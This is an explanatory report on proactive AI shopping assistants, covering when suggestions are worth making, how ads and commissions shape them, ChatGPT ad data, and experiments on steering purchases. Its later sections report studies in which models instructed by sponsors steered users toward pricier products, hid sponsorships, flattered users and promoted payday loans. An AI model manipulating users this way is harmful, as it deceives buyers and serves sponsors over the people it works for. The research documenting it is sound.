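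**An AI should make an offer before acting.** Shopping research supports this rule. *Delegation of Purchasing Tasks to AI* (Ahmad Husairi, 2024) reports three experiments in which people were less likely to adopt an AI if handing purchasing tasks to it restricted their choices and decisions. A NEOMA Business School article about the same research recommends leaving the final purchase decision to the consumer. Harari and Amir's experiment with office workers indicated that asking first may not make a suggestion more welcome, but asking is still the right rule for purchases because an unwanted order does far more harm than an unwanted question.

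**Suggestions should be easy to dismiss.** Writers who took part in *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* found suggestions less intrusive when they appeared at the edge of the screen and faded if ignored. In 1999, LookOut's animated assistant similarly made an apologetic gesture and vanished if nobody answered its question, after a delay that depended on how likely the user was to want the service. Easy dismissal lowers C, so more suggestions are worth making. The evidence consists of participants' comments and a designer's reasoning, and neither involved money. A suggestion about a refund with a deadline shouldn't disappear altogether, so it seems best to keep faded suggestions in a list, though this is also a judgment.

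**An assistant should learn from refusals.** The assistant built by Xuan and colleagues treats both rejected and ignored offers as examples of what to avoid, and gradually forgets them unless the user gives similar feedback again. The evidence for this approach comes from simulations and the small study with stories. A user who ignores or rejects an offer may not dislike it. Programmers told Kuo and colleagues that they often rejected suggestions because they were switching tasks, not because they disapproved. An assistant that gave too much weight to refusals from one busy afternoon might never mention a refund again. It could offer separate buttons for "not now" and "never", but it is unclear whether shoppers would use them.

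**Letting users opt in by topic** is a rule based mostly on judgment. Far more people in Clutch's survey wanted price alerts than seasonal reminders, so it is reasonable to let users choose, and a user who has chosen a topic is more likely to want a suggestion about it. But none of the experiments compared people who had picked their topics with people who received everything by default. Opting in also has the same main weakness as waiting for users to ask, since people can't choose a topic that hasn't occurred to them. Occasionally asking about a new topic would help if the assistant didn't ask again about topics the user had declined.

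The advice to wait for a natural break has better support, from the programmers' real work, but nobody in that study was shopping.

### Does acceptance show that a suggestion was worth making?

Many of these studies measure success by how often people accept suggestions or say they would. A tired user may tap "approve" to make a message go away, and one who has approved twenty grocery orders may no longer read the twenty-first. Parents who accept an offer of costumes might have bought the same ones anyway, in which case the suggestion gained them very little. Tang and colleagues therefore argue that acceptance rates alone can't show whether a proactive system is useful, and that researchers need evidence of what would have happened without it.

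The acceptance rate can rise because people are leaving, even if nobody likes the suggestions any better. *Causal Inference Struggles with Agency on Online Platforms* (2021) analyzed experiments on Twitter in which users could switch off notifications they disliked, so the people who still received them were no longer typical. Suppose 30 of an assistant's 100 users accept half of its suggestions and the other 70 accept a tenth. If each user gets one suggestion, the acceptance rate is 22% (15 + 7 out of 100). If 50 of the less interested users then mute the assistant, the rate among the rest rises to 34% (15 + 2 out of 50).

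Something like this may have happened with the programmers. Kuo and colleagues report that engagement stayed stable over the five days and conclude that repetition didn't make the offers after commits less useful. But the number of active users fell from 18 to 8 in that time, and those who found the offers tiresome may have stopped first. Some may have left for unrelated reasons, and the eight who continued beyond the required five days presumably saw some value in the assistant.

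The problem gets worse if an assistant learns from which suggestions people accept, because it then estimates how likely someone is to tap "approve" rather than how likely they are to want the suggestion. If fatigue leads people to approve more, the assistant becomes more confident and sends more messages, which tires them further. Refusals can mislead it in the opposite direction. A user who learns from a message that their internet bill has gone up might dismiss the offer to switch, then phone their provider and negotiate a discount, in which case the message was still useful.

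The objection is a good reason not to equate acceptance with benefit, but it doesn't undermine the threshold, which depends on what users want and gain. Some of the evidence also goes beyond acceptance. The experiment on how often to ask users a question measured how long they stayed, and the clothes shop had fewer returns as well as more sales. Returns are still an imperfect measure, because some people keep purchases they regret rather than go to the trouble of sending them back.

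A company could measure the benefit directly by withholding some suggestions that pass the threshold from a randomly chosen group of users. After several months, it could compare what people in each group had spent, saved and returned, and ask whether they were glad to have the assistant. The comparison would have to include anyone who muted the assistant, because otherwise the results would again leave out the most annoyed users.

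## How does the way an assistant earns money change what it suggests?

The company behind an assistant can earn money when people see or click on ads, when it takes a cut of their purchases, or when they renew a subscription. Only subscriptions give it as much reason to recommend keeping an old washing machine as buying a new one. So far, ChatGPT's ads appear below its answers, and the available measurements show no sign that advertisers can buy a place in the answers themselves. In one large sample, about one in seven ads were unrelated to the question.

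### Advertisements, commissions and subscriptions

On February 9, 2026, OpenAI began showing ads to logged-in adults in the United States who used ChatGPT's free version or Go, a plan that costs $8 a month. By August it had launched them in Britain, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). The first ads were links with a small picture. In October it started testing display ads, which rely more on images, as Bonifacic (2026) reported in *OpenAI is testing more ads in ChatGPT*.

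Advertisers pay OpenAI per thousand views or per click, so it earns money even if nobody buys anything. That gives it a reason to want more and longer conversations about products. Similarweb's *How ChatGPT Ads Are Reshaping Paid Search* found that 66.3% of the ads appeared after the user's second prompt or later. An OpenAI spokesperson said in AdExchanger's *I asked ChatGPT where my ads were* that ChatGPT has no set ad frequency and shows ads only when they are relevant.

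Meta plans to take a cut of the transactions people make through Muse. It would earn nothing from a message the user ignores, which is an advantage over advertising. But it would also earn nothing from helping the user get a $300 refund on a television, and it might have to give back part of an earlier commission. *Meta's Amusing Muse* (Siegler, 2026) describes an "Ideas" tab that Meta keeps updating, apparently using the user's chats and connected accounts. A cut of transactions would give Meta a reason to fill that tab with ideas that lead to purchases. If every shop paid the same percentage, Meta would have no reason to prefer one shop over another at the same price, but it would still earn more from an expensive washing machine than from a cheap one.

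A subscriber pays the same whichever product the assistant recommends. The company does best if the subscriber thinks the assistant is worth the money, so it has a good reason to find refunds and cheaper internet plans, but also to send messages that mainly remind the subscriber that the assistant is working. Background price checks cost the company money in computing power, so the most profitable subscriber is one who pays every month and needs very little.

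| Suggestion | Income from advertising | Income from a cut of purchases | Effect on subscriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request a refund for the television | None, unless an ad appears beside it | None, or a small loss | The user is more likely to renew |
| Order Halloween costumes | A payment for the view or click, if a shop sponsors the message | A share of the price | The user is more likely to renew only if glad of the offer |
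| Keep repairing the old washing machine | None, unless an ad appears beside it | None | The user is more likely to renew if the advice is good |

Companies can combine these sources of revenue. Muse has subscriptions as well as the planned transaction fee. OpenAI keeps them more separate, because dots are available only on plans without ads and the company takes no share of what they spend. ChatGPT's ads and its unsolicited messages therefore reach different people for now.

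Even subscribers can see paid content, because assistants often search through outside tools, whose owners can sell ads. *Ads for Agents* (2026) examined ads in tools that connect to assistants through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard. When a tool marked an ad within the text of its results, the marker disclosed the commercial relationship about three-quarters of the time but rarely separated the ad from the ordinary results. An assistant could therefore pass on a paid recommendation even though its provider earned nothing from it.

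Assistants can also favour expensive products for reasons unrelated to payment. Researchers at Cisco and Carnegie Mellon University gave 13 models fictional user profiles in 325,000 tests, according to The News International's *AI Chatbots push pricier flights to wealthy users, study finds* (2026). The flights Claude Opus 4.8 recommended to wealthy profiles cost an average of $198 more than those it recommended to low-income ones. That difference could result just from an assumption that rich people care less about price.

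### How a commission lowers the threshold

In the earlier example, a wanted suggestion was worth 8 points to the user and an unwanted one cost them 2, which gave a threshold of 20%. Now suppose the provider earns a commission worth 3 points on each purchase. Every wanted suggestion leads to a purchase, and so does one in three unwanted ones, perhaps because the user is tired or in a hurry. Suppose also that the provider cares about the user's points as much as its own. Its calculation is then:

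- **Wanted suggestion:** 8 + 3 = 11 points gained
- **Unwanted suggestion:** 2 − (1/3 × 3) = 1 point lost
- **Provider's threshold:** 1/(1 + 11) ≈ 8%

With a commission, the provider gains from suggestions that make the user worse off on average. When the assistant is only 10% sure, the user loses 1 point on average from a suggestion, but the provider can expect 1.2 points in commission (3 × (0.1 + 0.9/3)), so the combined total is positive, at 0.2 points.

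Most of the drop in the threshold comes from purchases people didn't want. If unwanted suggestions never led to a purchase, the threshold would fall only to 2/(2 + 11), or about 15%. If a third of them led to a purchase and the commission were 6 points, the provider would lose nothing on average by making an unwanted suggestion, and the threshold would be zero.

These numbers are invented, and some of the assumptions are generous to the provider. Few companies value their customers' welfare exactly as much as their own income, and one that cared only about commissions would make any suggestion with some chance of a sale. The 2-point penalty also has to cover the regret of people who buy something they don't want. Two points is probably too low for a washing machine, and a higher penalty would raise both thresholds. But some people who want a suggestion won't buy anything, which would reduce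 the commission.

When an assistant limits itself to a few messages a week, a commission can also change which suggestion it makes. Suppose it has room for one more message. It is 50% sure the user wants to hear about the refund and 40% sure they want costumes, and the benefits and costs are the same as before.

| Message | Value to the user | Expected commission | Total for the provider |
|---|---|---|---|
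| Refund | 0.5 × 8 − 0.5 × 2 = 3.0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| Costumes | 0.4 × 8 − 0.6 × 2 = 2.0 | 3 × (0.4 + 0.6/3) = 1.8 | 3.8 |

The provider gains more from sending the costume offer, even though the user would be better off hearing about the refund. Both messages are above the user's own 20% threshold, so a user who received the costume offer might be satisfied and never learn about the refund.

The risk of losing the user is the main thing that could offset the commission. If each unwanted suggestion also cost the provider 1.75 points in future income, its threshold would return to (1 + 1.75)/(1 + 1.75 + 11), or 20%. A 1% chance of driving away a user who would otherwise bring in 175 points over the years is enough to cause that loss on average.

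It is unclear whether people would leave that readily. In a January 2026 Ipsos survey, 63% of American adults said ads in AI search results would make them trust the results less. EMARKETER's *Retailers are stress testing the economics of ChatGPT ads* cites that figure but also quotes its analyst Marisa Jones, who doubts that users will leave "en masse", partly because they are good at ignoring ads. OpenAI reported in March that ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust and that few people dismissed the ads. That is reassuring about the ads people had seen by then, but it also means that OpenAI had lost little by showing them.

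Users can also punish a provider only for what they notice. Someone who gets a bad suggestion can't tell whether the assistant made a mistake or its provider lowered the threshold for making suggestions.

### When a commission does buyers no harm

The economists Roman Inderst and Marco Ottaviani studied the same conflict in human advisers, such as financial brokers. *Competition through Commissions and Kickbacks* (2012) describes two sellers competing for the recommendation of an adviser who knows better than the buyer which product is suitable. The adviser likes commissions but also wants to recommend the right product, because a bad recommendation could bring a lawsuit, a damaged reputation or a guilty conscience.

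A simple version of the model needs only three quantities. Let q be the probability that product A is the suitable one, w the value to the adviser of getting the recommendation right, and f the commission on each product. The adviser recommends A when

- f(A) + qw > f(B) + (1 − q)w
- q > 1/2 − (f(A) − f(B))/2w

If the commissions are equal, the adviser recommends whichever product is more likely to suit the buyer. If A pays 3 points more than B and w, the adviser's loss from bad advice, is 10, the adviser recommends A whenever q, the chance that A suits the buyer, is above 35%, even though B may be almost twice as likely to suit them. Raising w to 30 moves the cut-off to 45%. The adviser therefore favours the seller who pays more, but less strongly when bad advice hurts the adviser more.

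A seller with lower costs can afford a higher commission, so biased advice may direct buyers to a product that is cheaper to make. For this reason, Inderst and Ottaviani warn that capping commissions or requiring advisers to disclose them can sometimes reduce overall welfare. This does not necessarily mean that a biased recommendation is good for the person who receives it.

*How (Not) to Pay for Advice*, a 2012 paper, explains that commissions need not harm buyers who understand how the adviser earns money and take it into account. These buyers refuse to pay an inflated price on the adviser's word alone, and a commission can be useful because it gives the adviser a reason to find out which product suits them. If buyers naively believe that the advice is unbiased, sellers can charge high prices and use high commissions to get the adviser to recommend their products.

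This makes it important whether users of AI assistants know about the commission when they read a suggestion. Judging by the Quad survey's question about paid influence, many would probably be wary if they knew. But a message about a washing machine looks the same whether or not the provider earns anything from the sale. The argument that commissions encourage advisers to do their research is also weaker for an assistant, because it can compare twenty shops with far less effort than a broker can.

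Equal commissions do less to reduce bias in unsolicited suggestions than in requested ones. If the user has already decided to buy a washing machine, equal commissions on every model give the assistant no reason to favour one. When the assistant raises the subject itself, the alternative is to keep the old machine, which earns no commission, so the assistant still has a reason to suggest buying.

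### How an advertisement gets into ChatGPT

OpenAI uses a language model to infer what a user wants over several turns of conversation, then auctions the ad space, according to *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026). *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) describes the auction as a second-price auction weighted by relevance. In a simple auction of this kind, the company multiplies each bid by a relevance score, and the winner pays just enough to beat the runner-up.

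Suppose a washing machine maker bids $2 per click with a relevance of 0.9, and a mattress shop bids $4 with a relevance of 0.3. Multiplying bid by relevance gives the maker a score of 1.8 and the shop 1.2, so the maker wins and pays $1.33 per click (1.2/0.9). If the shop raises its bid to $7, its score rises to 2.1 and it wins, although its ad is no more useful to somebody with a leaking washing machine. The shop could also win with a low bid if no washing machine maker took part. OpenAI's documentation describes relevance as the main factor, so bids may count for less than they do in this example.

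Advertisers on ChatGPT write "context hints", short descriptions of the conversations where they want their ads to appear, and OpenAI's system looks for a match. They can't choose the exact questions. Similarweb found that 83% of the prompts that triggered ads in ChatGPT would not have triggered a Google Shopping ad, according to PYMNTS's *83% of ChatGPT Ad Triggers Don't Exist in Traditional Search*. Some of those prompts might have triggered another kind of Google ad. Still, the figure suggests that many ChatGPT users see ads before they have asked for a product, which makes the ads closer to push advertising.

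### How often the ads appear

The available figures range from none to nearly half of conversations, mainly because researchers counted different things.

Similarweb, which sells data on internet traffic, found ads on 14% of ChatGPT's responses to American desktop users in May 2026 and on 26% in June. OpenAI had opened a self-service system for advertisers on May 5, which probably explains much of the increase. *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries* (Deda, 2026) reports that SE Ranking, a search-marketing company, entered 50,006 commercial prompts on July 23 and got ads on 25.94% of them. Evertune's *ChatGPT Shows an Ad in 1 in 8 Responses* reports about half that rate. PPC Land's *Similarweb opens AI ad data* mentions a tracker by Adthena that found no ads in 169,560 British results in June, but OpenAI had only just begun showing ads in Britain.

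| Source | What it counted | Share with an ad |
|---|---|---|
| Similarweb | Responses to US desktop users, June 2026 | 26% |
| Deda | Commercial prompts in the US, July 23, 2026 | 25.94% |
| Evertune | Responses on 12 topics | About 12.5% |
| Adthena, in PPC Land | Results in Britain, June 2026 | 0% |

The differences between topics are even harder to reconcile. *ChatGPT Ads Appeared In 47% Of Video Gaming Chats, Data Shows* (Southern, 2026) reported in September that ads were also becoming more common in retail conversations among American desktop users. In contrast, Evertune found that games had the lowest rate of its 12 topics, at 6.7%, while home and garden had the highest, at 17.8%.

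Part of the gap may come from counting whole conversations in one case and single responses in the other. If each response has a 6.7% chance of carrying an ad, a conversation with nine responses has a 46% chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.933⁹). The number of ads was also growing quickly, so figures from different months could differ a lot.

Deda's figures allow a fairer comparison between topics, because SE Ranking used about 2,500 prompts for each of 20 topics on the same day. Ads appeared on 37.68% of business prompts and 34.88% of those about entertainment and hobbies, but on only about 15% of those about finance or travel. All the prompts were commercial, so the rates are presumably lower in ordinary conversations.

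### Advertisements for the wrong thing

SE Ranking also measured how well the ads matched the prompts. It used software to score how similar each ad was in meaning to its prompt, and counted the ad as off-topic if the pair scored no better than randomly shuffled pairs. By that test, 14.35% of the 12,974 ads were off-topic, or roughly 1,860. Staff checked a sample by hand and found other ads that had passed the test but didn't seem relevant, so the true share may be higher.

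Off-topic ads made up 2.6% of the ads on prompts about pets, compared with 51.1% for relationships and 54.2% for news and politics. Someone looking for a dating app for a serious relationship got an ad for a clothing retailer, and someone who wanted to subscribe to a newspaper got one for a Texas electricity company. A direct-mail company was the top advertiser in news and politics, probably because the system connected newspaper subscriptions with mail.

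These mismatches don't fit well with OpenAI's statement that ads appear only when relevant. They aren't evidence of deception, though, since a clothing ad under a question about dating apps is easy to ignore. An ad for a relevant product that is slightly worse than the best option would be harder to detect and could cost the user more.

In the same data, ChatGPT cited the advertiser's website in the answer above the ad in only 3.63% of cases and mentioned its brand in 4.44%. Seer Interactive's *Our Early View of ChatGPT Ads*, based on 3,697 ads, found the advertiser in the answer 5.4% of the time. If companies were buying recommendations along with their ads, these shares should be much higher. But neither company compared answers to the same question with and without an ad, so they could have missed a smaller influence. The low overlap also means that the advertised product is usually not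 one ChatGPT recommended.

Keeping ads out of an assistant's answers matters because people object strongly to mixing the two, and because models may be easy to influence. In *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), participants found ads in a chatbot's answers manipulative once they learned about them. Goodie, a marketing company, describes an April 2026 test in which researchers at Princeton and the University of Washington gently suggested that models favour a sponsor. It reports that 18 of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time, although it cost nearly twice as much as the alternative.

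### Who sees them

Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaë Metaxa studied which users get ads in *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads* (August 2026). Three of them later discussed the work for the Brookings Institution in *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026). The four researchers created 91 simulated accounts to represent people from neighbourhoods with different incomes and racial or ethnic groups. According to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them*, they used 335 prompts in more than 127,000 conversations and collected 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers. That is fewer than three ads per 100 conversations, far below the rates the marketing companies found.

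Accounts from poorer neighbourhoods were more likely to get ads. The odds of seeing one fell by about 2% for every additional $1,000 in median household income, so they would be about a third lower where income was $20,000 higher (0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67). The researchers found no statistically significant relationship with race, but cautioned that they had too few accounts to rule one out.

The study can't explain the income difference. OpenAI might predict that some people are more likely to click, advertisers might target certain places, or the simulated conversations might have differed in ways that attracted ads. Simulated accounts also have no real history of purchases or clicks, which could change what a person sees. All the simulated accounts could receive ads, but among real users, richer people are more likely to pay for a plan without them, so the overall difference is probably larger.

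### Do advertisements pay for free access?

OpenAI says that hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT and that the free and Go versions need a great deal of computing power. It argues that ads help pay for this, so people with little money can use better models. Users can avoid the ads by upgrading to Plus or, in the free version, by accepting fewer messages a day. Fortune's *OpenAI to begin putting ads in ChatGPT* (2026) also gives the high cost of running advanced models as a motive. Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* concludes that most consumers will put up with ads to keep free access.

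How much the ads contribute is less certain. Rijo (2026) reports in *ChatGPT ad visits earn shops $0.89 against $2.45 for Google search ads* that one advertiser paid $1.72 per click. Similarweb found that people clicked on 0.50% of ads in June. If those two figures were typical, OpenAI would earn $8.60 from 1,000 ads (5 × $1.72), and a free user would have to see about 930 ads a month to match the revenue from the $8 Go subscription. With an ad on 26% of responses, the user would need nearly 3,600 responses to see that many. Most free users probably cost OpenAI much less than $8, so ads could still cover a useful part of that cost.

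The price may not last, however. Rijo calculates that a click would have to cost about $0.26 to give shops the same return as a Google ad. To keep charging more than that, OpenAI would have to make its ads lead to more purchases. To earn more without raising the price, it would have to show more ads. Either change would increase the pressure on users.

Critics mostly accept that the ads are harmless in their present form but worry about the pressure that depending on advertising creates. The University of Sydney's *OpenAI will put ads in ChatGPT* (2026) asks whether voluntary safeguards will hold once the company relies on ad revenue. *First Look at OpenAI Ads* (Battelle, 2026) compares the first ads with Google's and Facebook's equally modest early ads, and points out that OpenAI reserved the right to add new formats and ways of buying ads. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince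 You to Buy Something?* describes AI companies as copying social media's business of selling attention. The Canadian legal clinic CIPPIC is concerned that advertisers become a second group of customers whose interests compete with those of users.

There is already some evidence that the limits on ads can change. In February, OpenAI said ads could not appear near sensitive or regulated topics such as health and politics. On July 23, SE Ranking found ads on 28.69% of healthcare prompts, and in August *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026) reported that the company's ad rules had changed four times since March. The healthcare prompts were commercial, so many may have concerned ordinary products rather than illness. But the rules changed within months, while advertising was still a small part of OpenAI's business.

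*OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, adds that users have no way to check whether a company has adjusted its model to favour a product. Outsiders could partly check by asking the same questions from free and paid accounts and comparing the answers. That would reveal a bias that affects only people who see ads, but not one that OpenAI had built into the model for everyone.

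## Can an assistant steer purchases without the buyer noticing?

An assistant can steer small purchases without most buyers noticing. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, 61% of people picked a sponsored e-book after talking to an AI instructed to promote it, compared with 22% of those who used a search page. Fewer than a quarter of those who talked to that AI reported any bias, and "Sponsored" labels made little difference. But everyone in the experiment had come to choose a book, so the experiment can't show whether an assistant has more influence when it suggests buying something without being asked.

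### From good reasons to a bad week

Buying advice can be either manipulation or rational persuasion. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes manipulation, which gets around a person's reasoning, from rational persuasion, which does not hide its goal and relies on facts and reasons that the person can examine and reject.

An assistant persuades by giving reasons when it says that one washing machine costs $80 more than another but has a five-year guarantee instead of a two-year one. The user can check both claims and decide that the longer guarantee isn't worth $80. If the assistant adds that its provider earns a commission, the user can take that into account too.

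Selective presentation is harder to judge, because every short answer leaves something out. Suppose two machines are equally loud, but the assistant mentions noise only when it describes the one that earns no commission. Every sentence is true, but the user is led to think the other machine is quieter. This is manipulation if the purpose of the omission is to keep the user from weighing something that matters to them, and otherwise it is just a poor summary.

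An assistant can also be selective in what it asks. If it never asks whether the user minds noise, a quieter machine may never come up. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) tested this technique on simulated shoppers, who ended up worse off only when the AI was explicitly told to leave out an important feature of the rival product. A milder incentive had no effect. No real people took part, so the test shows that the technique is possible, but not that shops use it.

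In concealed sponsorship, a manufacturer pays for the assistant to name its product first, and the assistant presents the choice as its own. The user doesn't know to treat the recommendation with extra caution.

An assistant can also exploit a mood or a need. A user writes late at night that they have had a terrible week and the kitchen has flooded again. The assistant answers that they deserve something that finally works, and offers the most expensive machine with next-day delivery. Quick delivery is a good reason to buy, but telling the user what they deserve only discourages them from comparing prices.

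Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind distinguish harm in the process from harm in the outcome. If an assistant manipulates someone into buying a washing machine, it has bypassed their judgement even if they are delighted with the machine. The researchers ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, in which Gemini 3 Pro argued for one side of a question about public policy, finance or health. How often the model used manipulative techniques did not reliably predict whether it changed people's beliefs or behaviour. Researchers therefore have to test a sales message on people to find out how well it works.

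### Choosing between two novels

*Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment on purchases, run in January 2024. In it, 528 people in Britain had ten minutes to chat with a shopping assistant based on GPT-4, then said which of two Haruki Murakami novels they would buy. The assistant had instructions to subtly favour *Norwegian Wood* with some people and *Kafka on the Shore* with the others, but not to lie.

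In one conversation, a participant said they liked fantasy and crime novels. The assistant was promoting *Norwegian Wood*, a realistic love story. It admitted that *Kafka on the Shore* was closer to fantasy, but then praised the participant's "adventurous spirit", which gave no information about either book, and recommended *Norwegian Wood* as a change from their usual reading.

Each novel's share of the choices was about 36 percentage points higher when the assistant promoted it than when the assistant promoted the other one. No group had a neutral assistant, but if the steering worked equally well in both directions, it switched about 18% of people to the promoted novel in each case.

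Afterwards, 39% of people didn't recognize that the assistant had tried to influence them. The figure would probably be higher in an ordinary shop, because the researchers had told everyone beforehand that the assistant served a seller who preferred to sell some books over others. They also offered £2 for correct answers about the steering. Even people who noticed the steering were more likely to choose the promoted novel, though perhaps by a smaller margin than those who didn't (p = 0.09).

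*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, 2025) describes a randomized trial in which 233 people made decisions about purchases and about emotional matters such as resolving a conflict. An AI given only a manipulative goal swayed them about as effectively as one that also used established psychological tactics. A company might therefore be able to manipulate its customers without any expertise in psychology.

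### Choosing from a whole catalogue

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, by Francesco Salvi, Alejandro Cuevas and Manoel Horta Ribeiro of Princeton University, used a task more like real shopping. In January and February 2026, 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books each picked one to receive from a catalogue of 5,495, with an average price of $7.40. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the books that people saw as sponsored. Sponsored books were therefore no better or worse than the others on average, and someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time.

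Some people used a search page, and the rest talked to one of five AI models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

| What people used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| AI that showed sponsored books first but described all books neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| AI with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
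| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| AI with instructions to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

People who reported bias named the books they thought were promoted, and their detection score is the share of those books that were sponsored. Anyone who reported no bias scored zero, which was most people, because they suspected nothing. Among those who talked to the openly persuasive AI, 22.3% reported bias, and 80.1% of the books those people named were sponsored, so the average detection score was about 17.9% (0.223 × 0.801).

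Replacing the search page with a chat made no significant difference by itself. Instructing the AI to persuade people did make a difference, and the results didn't differ significantly between the five models. When the AI also had to hide its intent, people bought fewer sponsored books, but still far more than with the search page, and only 14.6% of them reported bias.

The AI mostly relied on selective presentation. It rarely made false claims about sponsored books, but it wrote on average 67 more words about each of them than about the others. It also described the other books flatly or with caveats. Salvi and colleagues found that people were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the AI had talked down the alternatives. Praise for the sponsored books was so common that its effect was hard to measure. The AI picked its own tactics in each conversation, so these correlations don't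 prove which tactic worked.

After choosing a book, people could keep it or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant differences between the groups. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the choice again. In the three groups with a persuasive AI, the share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points, so roughly one in seven of those who had first kept their book changed their minds. In the search group it fell by 1.2 points, which was not statistically significant.

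People can recognize favouritism when they have something to compare it with. In *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), researchers showed 34 people manipulative and neutral replies side by side, and 91% recognized the reply that favoured a brand. Only half recognized excessive flattery. A shopper sees just one reply and doesn't know what a neutral assistant would have written.

### What people do with a label

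The "Sponsored" labels in Salvi and colleagues' experiment made people about twice as good at identifying the promoted books, but didn't significantly reduce how often they chose them. The difference of 5.7 percentage points could be due to chance (p = 0.47), though a modest benefit is still possible. The groups with and without labels also took part about two weeks apart, which makes the comparison less reliable. The researchers suspect that people took the label as a fact about the book and did not realize that the AI's arguments were part of the promotion. In some conversations, the AI presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

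A more explicit disclosure worked better in an experiment on politics. In July 2026, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy (*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 2026). Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without any disclosure, and by 13.1 points with a prominent label saying that the content was AI-generated. The label probably made little difference because at least 98% of people in every group, with or without a label, recognized that they were talking to an AI.

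A third group saw the same label along with the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its goal. Their support rose by only 6.3 points. They also argued back more and found the campaign's methods less acceptable.

This disclosure may have worked better than Salvi and colleagues' labels because people learned what the chatbot was trying to do to them, not just that someone had paid. But the instruction to hide the goal may have put people off more than the goal itself, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. People may also care more about being misled on public policy than on which novel to read. Even people who saw the instructions shifted their views about half as much as those who didn't.

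Warnings about an AI's behaviour don't always help. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), an experiment with 2,610 people, some labels warned that a chatbot was sycophantic, meaning it tended to flatter users and agree with them. These labels made people trust the chatbot slightly less but didn't reduce its influence on them.

### When a company asks the model to favour a sponsor

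The AIs in the book experiments had instructions to persuade. A real company might only hint that it would like to sell certain products, and how hard the assistant pushed them would then depend on the model. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 23 models. This is the April 2026 test of sponsored flights that the marketing company Goodie summarized.

Each model played the assistant on a flight-booking site. Its system prompt, the instructions a company gives a model before the conversation, encouraged but didn't require it to favour airlines that paid the site a commission. In one test, a user asked for a recommendation, and the model could offer a sponsored flight or a similar one at about half the price. In another, the user had already chosen a cheaper airline and only wanted to book, so any mention of the sponsored flight was an unsolicited suggestion.

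| Model | Recommended the dearer sponsored flight | Brought up the sponsored flight unasked | Hid the sponsorship when it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 100% | 37% |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 70% | 71% | 69% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 88% | 89% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 80% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28% | 74% | 98% |

These are averages across richer and poorer users, and across different amounts of reasoning where the researchers varied that. The 74% figure for Claude is uncertain because the paper also gives much lower rates of 28% for poorer users and 50% for richer ones.

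A model that did well on one test could do badly on another. Claude Opus 4.5 was the least likely of the five to recommend the more expensive flight, and it almost never described the sponsored flight more favourably than the one the user wanted. But when it mentioned a sponsored flight, it almost never said that the airline was paying. Grok 4.1 Fast disclosed the payment more often, but described the sponsored flight more favourably about 96% of the time. The researchers found no false statements about the flights in any model's answers.

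Across all 23 models, richer users got the sponsored recommendation 64% of the time and poorer users 49%. Telling a model to serve only the customer usually reduced sponsored recommendations, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often still recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time.

The researchers also tested how models advise a user in financial trouble. They encouraged the models to promote payday lenders, which offer short-term loans at very high cost, if this was necessary for the user's benefit. Claude Opus 4.5 disregarded the encouragement almost entirely, suggesting such a loan in at most 1% of its answers, while all the other models they report on did so more than 60% of the time.

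*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the tests in May on GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and ten open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The ten recommended the sponsored flight 47% of the time on average, so the basic result doesn't depend on one group of models. The exact rates are less certain because another AI classified the answers. With different AI judges, the recommendation rate for the same answers ranged from 47% to 71%, and the share that hid a sponsorship ranged from 5% to 34%. The last column of the table above is therefore the least reliable.

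Raising the site's commission from 1% to 20% of the ticket price changed GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate by at most 7 percentage points, while raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased it by about 80 points. A company that wanted this old model to favor higher commissions would have to include that in its instructions.

Users can defend themselves by adding one sentence to their request. Asking for a neutral comparison table and then the cheapest acceptable flight cut the ten models' average rate from 47% to 1%. Simply asking for the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule cut it to 2.4%, so most of the benefit may come from giving the model a clear rule rather than from the table. Such a rule is easy to write for flights that differ mainly in price, but harder for washing machines, which also differ in noise, size and reliability. Someone who receives an unsolicited suggestion has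 no request to add the sentence to. They could make it a standing instruction, but neither team tested that.

These tests show how models respond to a sponsor's instructions. They don't show that OpenAI, Meta or any other provider gives its models such instructions. The tested models also came out before dots and Muse, and newer ones may behave better or worse.

### If the assistant speaks first

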